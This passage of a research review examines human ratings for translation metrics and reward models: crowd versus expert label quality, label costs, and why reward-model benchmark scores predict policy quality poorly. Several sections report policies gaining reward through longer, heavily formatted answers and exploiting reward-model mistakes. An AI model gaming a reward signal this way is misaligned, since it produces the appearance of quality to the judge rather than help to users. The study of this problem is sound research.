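Machine translation researchers train models called metrics to score translations. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models are much the same, since both take a generated text and return a score that should match human judgment. In one of his tests, which was built for reward models, a small metric from 2022 picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Translation researchers also have years of ratings from both crowd workers and professionals, which chatbot research mostly lacks.

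*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of expert and crowd ratings. The study used ten translations of each news text from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. Two or three of the ten were by human translators. Crowd workers and six professional translators scored the sentences on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the surrounding text in view. Each sentence got one crowd rating and three professional ones.

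| | Crowd workers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human translations | 5.31, 5.20, 5.04 | 5.16, 4.90, 4.32 |
| English to German, machine translations | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, human translations | 5.09, 5.03 | 4.34, 4.29 |
| Chinese to English, machine translations | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 |

The professional translators scored every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers gave nearly everything about a 5, and the Chinese-to-English translation they scored highest came from a machine. Each average covers well over a thousand sentences, so random mistakes should have largely cancelled out, and the crowd workers apparently overlooked faults that the professionals noticed. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar result from an earlier project in 11 languages, where crowd workers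 scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

The crowd ratings were still quite useful for German. Of the 45 pairs among the ten versions, only 3 were ordered differently by the crowd averages and the professional averages. For Chinese, 17 of 44 pairs were ordered differently (the professionals' scores for the remaining pair were tied). Many of the Chinese-to-English systems were so close in quality that their order hardly matters, but the crowd workers also ranked one of the two human translations seventh.

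In their better-known result, Freitag and colleagues compared WMT's own ratings with the judgments of six other professionals who marked individual errors. The correlation was low for German and negative for Chinese. Expertise can't fully explain this, because researchers and translators, not crowd workers, had supplied WMT's German ratings. They ranked a deliberately free but accurate human translation last of ten, whereas the crowd workers in the newer study ranked it fifth. For Chinese, WMT's crowd workers never saw the original text and judged each translation against a human reference, which penalizes good translations with different wording.

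### A million crowd ratings and a hundred thousand professional ones

Google's work on MetricX, a series of translation metrics, shows how useful each kind of rating is as training data. For *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) had about a million crowd ratings covering some 40 language pairs and about 114,000 professional ratings covering three. They trained the same 3.7-billion-parameter model on the crowd ratings alone, on the professional ratings alone, or on the crowd ratings and then the professional ones. The table shows how well each version's scores matched professional ratings from 2022, first for English to German and then for Chinese to English.

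| Training ratings | Translations of the same sentence ranked correctly | Correlation, single translations | Correlation, system averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 59.8%, 51.5% | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.83, 0.97 |
| Professional only | 60.8%, 52.7% | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.73, 0.86 |
| Crowd, then professional | 61.5%, 54.1% | 0.52, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.89 |

The first column is closest to what a reward model does. In that column, the professional ratings did slightly better than about nine times as many crowd ratings, and training on both in sequence did best. However, the test favors the professional ratings because its scores come from the same method of marking errors. In addition, most of the crowd ratings were for languages that the test didn't include.

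The model trained only on crowd ratings did best in the last column, which compares whole translation systems. Juraska and colleagues found this trade-off throughout their experiments, with agreement on system averages usually highest at the start of training and falling as the model improved on single translations.

Combining crowd and professional ratings can work better than using either alone because they have different weaknesses. Suppose a model has to learn how heavily to penalize a mistranslated word. A million crowd ratings give a very stable estimate, but it is 0.2 too low because crowd workers overlook such errors. The professional ratings are right on average, but there are fewer of them, so their estimate is typically off by 0.3. A weighted average with 69% of the weight on the crowd estimate is typically off by only 0.17. Juraska and colleagues got a similar effect by lowering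 the learning rate for the second stage, so that the model started from the crowd workers' standard and moved only part of the way toward the professionals'. WorldPM used the same order, training on forum votes before HelpSteer2's ratings.

Later versions kept the crowd ratings in the second stage. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) mixed them with the professional ratings because a model trained only on professional ratings loses accuracy in languages those ratings don't cover. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes an equal mix in which a tag labels each example with its type of rating, so the model can learn both standards without confusing them.

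Google did little filtering of the crowd ratings. Leaving out those from the earliest years made the metric slightly worse, even though the 2023 team doubted their quality. The one exception was a batch of 2021 ratings of translations into English, which lowered the Chinese-to-English results when included.

### Experts who disagree with each other

The professional translators used as the standard so far also differed among themselves. The six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations each judged an equal share of every system's output, yet the strictest assigned 79% more error points than the most lenient. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between two such professionals of 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, where 1 is perfect. The professionals who scored translations from 0 to 6 and those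 who marked errors ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for single sentences had a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

A reliable ranking therefore requires many professional ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reproducing their full ranking with a correlation of 0.9 would take 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. A reward model learns from labels on single outputs, and one expert's label is much less reliable than the average of a thousand.

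Experts in less exact fields may not share a standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts in language technology and IT had given to business proposals. Without adaptation, the model's scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. Even with the best method for each expert, the exact-match rate ranged from 23% to 46%. The experts had also written down their criteria, but adding these to a description of the expert's background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine and better for only one.

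Lin and colleagues suggest that much of an expert's judgment is tacit, and that the written criteria, collected after the scoring, may partly be rationalizations. The method may also explain the result, since it changed the model's weights using only a few examples per expert, and people might make better use of the same criteria. If Lin and colleagues are right, though, specialists can't simply write guidelines for cheaper labelers to apply, as they do in Coyne's extension model.

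Clear instructions did help in another project. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to build a test set for models that judge answers about images. In early trials, all three experts on an item agreed about whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had objected to details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told them to look only for major errors and omissions, agreement rose to 75%. If the experts' errors were independent, their individual accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, and each label carried almost 40% more information at the same hourly pay. Part of the gain must have come from the question being easier.

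In the same project, experts also checked responses on mathematics and college-level subjects. The researchers had used an answer key to select only responses with the right final answer, but the experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. No crowd workers checked the same responses, so it is unclear how many of the flaws they would have caught.

### What labels cost

Few projects publish what they pay labelers. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. For cheaper labelers, some of the best figures come from studies of simpler language tasks. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that three crowd labels on one example cost about £0.41. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares crowd workers with local students on the task of deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The table adds figures from projects in earlier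 sections.

| Labelers | Task | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Opinions about particular aspects of a subject | £0.14 per label |
| Crowd workers | Meaning of "they" | $0.41 per label, $0.93 per usable label |
| Local students | Meaning of "they" | $0.69 per label |
| Skywork's trained labelers | Pairs of chatbot answers | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |
| ClinAlign's physicians | Pairs of medical answers | At most $0.72 per label |
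| ProMedical's physicians | Reference labels | $4 per item |
| Multimodal RewardBench's experts | Answers about images | $250 an hour |

The pronoun study has two prices for crowd labels because the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers. At the lower price, crowd workers cost less per correct label than students, but cost per correct label is a poor measure because random guessing between two answers is right half the time. The study's figures imply that the crowd workers were about 69% accurate, compared with 81% for the students. If the task is a two-way choice, the break-even rule makes a student's label worth 2.8 crowd labels, and it cost only 1.7 times as much at the lower price. At the higher price, which counts only usable crowd labels, a student's label cost less than a crowd label.

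Specialists can also be worth their price. If errors are random, one label from ClinAlign's physicians is worth between 2.1 and 4 of the original labels on the same pairs. The project's whole cost, spread over three labels per pair, comes to $0.72 per label, 1.8 times the pronoun study's $0.41. At those prices, physician labels are the better purchase unless crowd labels can be bought for less than $0.18 to $0.34 each.

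That result depends on very low pay, since ClinAlign's costs come to about $24 an hour. At $250 an hour, each physician label would cost about $7.50, or 18 times as much as a crowd label, and would not be worth the price. For the price of one physician label, the project could have 17 crowd workers vote on the pair. If each worker is right 66% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

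The limit is just as strict for ordinary comparisons. If crowd labels cost $0.41 and are 73% accurate, even a perfect label is worth only $1.94, which an expert at $250 an hour earns in 28 seconds. Yasunaga and colleagues had a better reason to pay that rate because they were building a test set, where a wrong label distorts the score of every model tested.

All of these prices apply only if the crowd's errors are random. Thousands of crowd ratings of the Chinese-to-English translations failed to show that the human versions were better, so crowd ratings could not have replaced translators' ratings at any price. To find out whether its crowd's errors are random, a project can collect a dozen or more crowd votes on each of a few hundred pairs and have several specialists judge the same pairs. If the crowd majority matches the specialists far more often than single crowd workers do, the errors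 are mostly random and the cheaper labels are probably the better purchase. If the majority does hardly better, the crowd workers share a misconception or a different standard, and more of their labels won't help.

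## Whether a better reward-model score gives a better trained model

Most of the gains described so far are in scores on tests of reward models, including HelpSteer2's 15-point lead over HH-RLHF and the improvements from Skywork's filtering. But developers build reward models to train policies, and a high test score doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between test scores and policy quality the "proxy gap". In NVIDIA's experiments with HelpSteer3-Preference, the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy.

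### How the tests changed

By the time NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, the best reward models scored above 95% on *RewardBench* (2024), which left little room to tell them apart. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the chosen answer put its result in a box and the rejected one put it after "# Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly just by preferring boxed results. For some of the harder chat questions, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, which Wang and colleagues point out favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

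Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on the old benchmark with their scores on a new one. The two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the researchers had trained themselves without tuning them to the new benchmark.

RM-Bench dealt with the formatting problem by taking its chat answers from a single model, GPT-4o. In 2025, NVIDIA raised the best RM-Bench score from 70.1% to 85.5% with a generative reward model that wrote 32 critiques of each answer and averaged their scores. A single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as an ordinary score, so this method is impractical for most policy training.

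RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unreleased real chatbot conversations. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score for random guessing to 25%. The benchmark also tests factual accuracy and whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Another new category has questions with several right answers. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

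Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. The 8B Skywork model, trained on 26 million filtered pairs, had the top score in the 2025 paper at 84.1%, but it scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. Predicting people's preferences is also still difficult. In *R-Align* (2026), the generative reward models scored only 73 to 76% on HelpSteer3 comparisons.

### The HelpSteer3 reversal

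Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with each of three reward models: the English and multilingual models from HelpSteer3-Preference, and NVIDIA's 2024 model, trained on HelpSteer2's labels. They tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score | Characters per answer |
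|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| Older | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 3,558 |

Neither benchmark ranks the reward models in the same order as their policies. JudgeBench correctly ranks the English model first, but it ranks the older model last. RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct, match the policy order most closely. The older and English models scored 92% on these, and the multilingual model scored 86.5%. On the hard comparisons, the older model scored slightly worse than guessing, yet the policy trained with it beat the multilingual model's by 11 points.

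One likely reason is that the judge has the same preferences. The English model's policy wrote longer answers and went from fewer than one heading per answer to nine. When a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, it added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that beginners may find such extras useful, but a judge that favors long answers would reward the extras whether or not they helped.

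Longer answers can't explain all of the improvement, because the older model's policy gained 18 points with answers only 18% longer. Its answers contained four times as many headings as before, so formatting may have helped. The multilingual model's policy had the smallest gain of the three, 7 points, but it is the most convincing because its answers became slightly shorter. The paper doesn't report scores corrected for style.

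The training runs also differed. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual run used prompts in 13 languages other than English, although the tests are largely in English. The best English policy came after 430 updates, or about 27,500 prompts, compared with 90 updates for the multilingual policy and 100 for the policy trained with the older reward model. The English run also used a lower learning rate, because at the higher one its policy collapsed around update 140. Because of these differences, the reversal can't be attributed to the reward models alone.

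A style-corrected test might have favored the multilingual model. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on its hard chat comparisons produced policies that scored better on Arena Hard after correcting for length and formatting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same correction to compare reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Policies trained with the smallest model tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while those trained with the largest kept length much more stable and had the highest Arena Hard scores. In this comparison too, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better policy.

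### What HelpSteer2 added to its policies

The policy results for HelpSteer2 are modest. Wang and colleagues first trained the Llama 3 70B base model to imitate conversations from either Open Assistant or Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations that mostly came from stronger language models. They then applied the reward model or the labels in several ways. SteerLM, for instance, trains a policy on answers tagged with the reward model's scores and then prompts it for answers with high scores.

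| Training | MT Bench (out of 10) | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant only | 6.75 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Open Assistant, then SteerLM | 7.44 | 19.2 | 57% |
| Daring Anteater only | 7.96 | 39.6 | 60% |
| Daring Anteater, then PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 56% |
| Daring Anteater, then repeated DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 63% |
| Daring Anteater, then SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 39.1 | 59% |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training a policy on a reward model's scores. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true statements over common falsehoods.

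Using better example conversations raised the MT Bench score by 1.21 points, and the reward model then added at most 0.32. The researchers also used MT Bench to choose which version of each policy to keep. Arena Hard scores barely changed relative to their margin of error, which was more than 2 points either way. PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4 points, possibly because the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions. The reward model helped more when the policy was first trained on the weaker Open Assistant conversations.

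NVIDIA cited these policies as evidence of data efficiency. On every test, at least one of them matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, using about 1% of the 10 million examples Meta had used. However, no single policy did so on all the tests, and the model trained only on Daring Anteater was already close to Meta's without any of HelpSteer2's labels. Larger aligned models had written most of Daring Anteater's conversations, so the small dataset relied on a great deal of earlier work.

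### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Language-model judges and differing prompts make these results hard to interpret. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided both problems. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had nine well-known reward models score them. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and used the pairs to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

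RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the policies' ratings. The table shows four of the nine reward models. Each rating has a margin of about 10 points.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Policy's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 93.8% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 92.5% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, trained on HelpSteer2 | 92.0% | 1172 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.8% | 1189 |
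| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |

Training with either Skywork model or with NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer2 model had no detectable benefit. ArmoRM did somewhat better than the Skywork models, even though it had supplied most of their training labels. The policy trained with the best of the nine reward models reached a rating of 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting model. Correcting the ratings for length and formatting changed the order very little.

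This doesn't mean a high RewardBench score is harmful, because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose high-scoring reward models, and in such a narrow range small chance differences can reverse a correlation. Their own benchmark predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.77. But with nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had tried many measures. The best predictor of the ratings, which came from Chatbot Arena votes, was accuracy on earlier votes from the same site. That supports testing a reward model on the judgments of the people its policy will serve.

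### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale and found that it depends on how a developer uses the reward model. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy, on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

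With PPO, the correlation was much weaker. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 all gave policies about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO policy averaged 60.3. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best version of the policy saved during training, which may hide some failures later in the runs.

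Some of the highest-scoring reward models were among the worst for PPO. They had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy was trained on other prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

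Matching may matter less for other training methods. In Frick's experiment, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced one of the best policies, at 1204, while a larger one from that family reached only 1173. Those reward models scored a fixed set of answers once, whereas under PPO the policy keeps producing new answers, which creates more chances for the reward model to overrate one.

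### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this weak link mathematically. Methods like PPO make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. In the simplest case, the strength of the push is

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

Suppose a policy produces a good and a bad answer equally often. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the policy gradient toward the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another scores them 0.55 and 0.45, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, although both reward models rank the answers correctly.

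Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores for a policy's own answers vary. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance. Multiplying all the scores by ten would solve the problem in the example, so they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model gives the policy's answers similar scores. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

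To test the theory, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth and trained reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The training pairs came from the policy, from an existing dataset of other models' answers, or from a mixture of the two. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
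|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance but −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative figure comes largely from the perfect but compressed reward model, which the researchers built to make this point, and they say accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because a policy eventually exploits a reward model's mistakes. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate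 for the policy to improve as much by the true standard.

When a reward model only picks the best of several finished answers, the size of the gaps between their scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal. This fits Malik's finding that the correlation is strong for picking answers and weak for PPO.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, shows that some reward-model mistakes can help when a policy gives mediocre answers much more often than excellent ones. Suppose it gives a poor answer worth 0 half the time, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 45% of cases and an excellent one worth 1 in 5%. The average is 0.275. By the formula above, the push toward the mediocre answer is 0.10 and the push toward the excellent one is only 0.04, so training at first mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely.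 A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would avoid this. Mistakes about answers the policy almost never gives make little difference either way.

An ordinary benchmark counts all these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues weighted errors by how much harm they were expected to do, which usually predicted policy quality better, though the correlation could still be weak. *R-Align* studied generative reward models and also assessed the reasons they gave. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality, while the score that included reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The models were all within 3 points of each other in accuracy, so accuracy could hardly have distinguished them.

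### What this means for claims about small datasets

Wang and colleagues never trained a policy with their HH-RLHF reward model, so HelpSteer2's 15-point lead measures only how well the reward models rank answers. Part of that lead would probably carry over to a policy, since very weak reward models produced worse policies in Malik's PPO runs. There is much less reason to expect small leads to carry over, such as the gain of about one point on RewardBench from Skywork's selection over the unfiltered pool, or the 1.4 points from NVIDIA's filtering of disputed judgments. In Malik's runs, a range of almost 19 points on a harder benchmark made little difference to the policy.

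Benchmarks can also miss an advantage of a smaller set. When Lin, Lu and colleagues trained reward models on the clearest half of HH-RLHF, the reward models were no more accurate but produced better policies, perhaps because wider score gaps sped up training, as Razin's theory predicts.

To compare a small and a large dataset fairly, researchers would train both reward models from the model the policy starts from, then train both policies on the same prompts for the same number of updates. People should judge the results, or the results should at least be corrected for style. NVIDIA's Arena Hard scores, 87.0 with the larger English set and 80.7 with the older and smaller HelpSteer2 labels, meet few of these conditions, so they don't show that the larger set was better either.

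It may matter more which model wrote the answers that people label. Razin's reward model trained on the policy's own answers had the lowest accuracy on other models' answers, but it was the best of the trained models at separating the policy's answers, which are the ones it would have to score. OpenAI's 2019 summarizers also did better with labels collected during training. A downloaded dataset, small or large, usually contains no answers from the developer's own policy.
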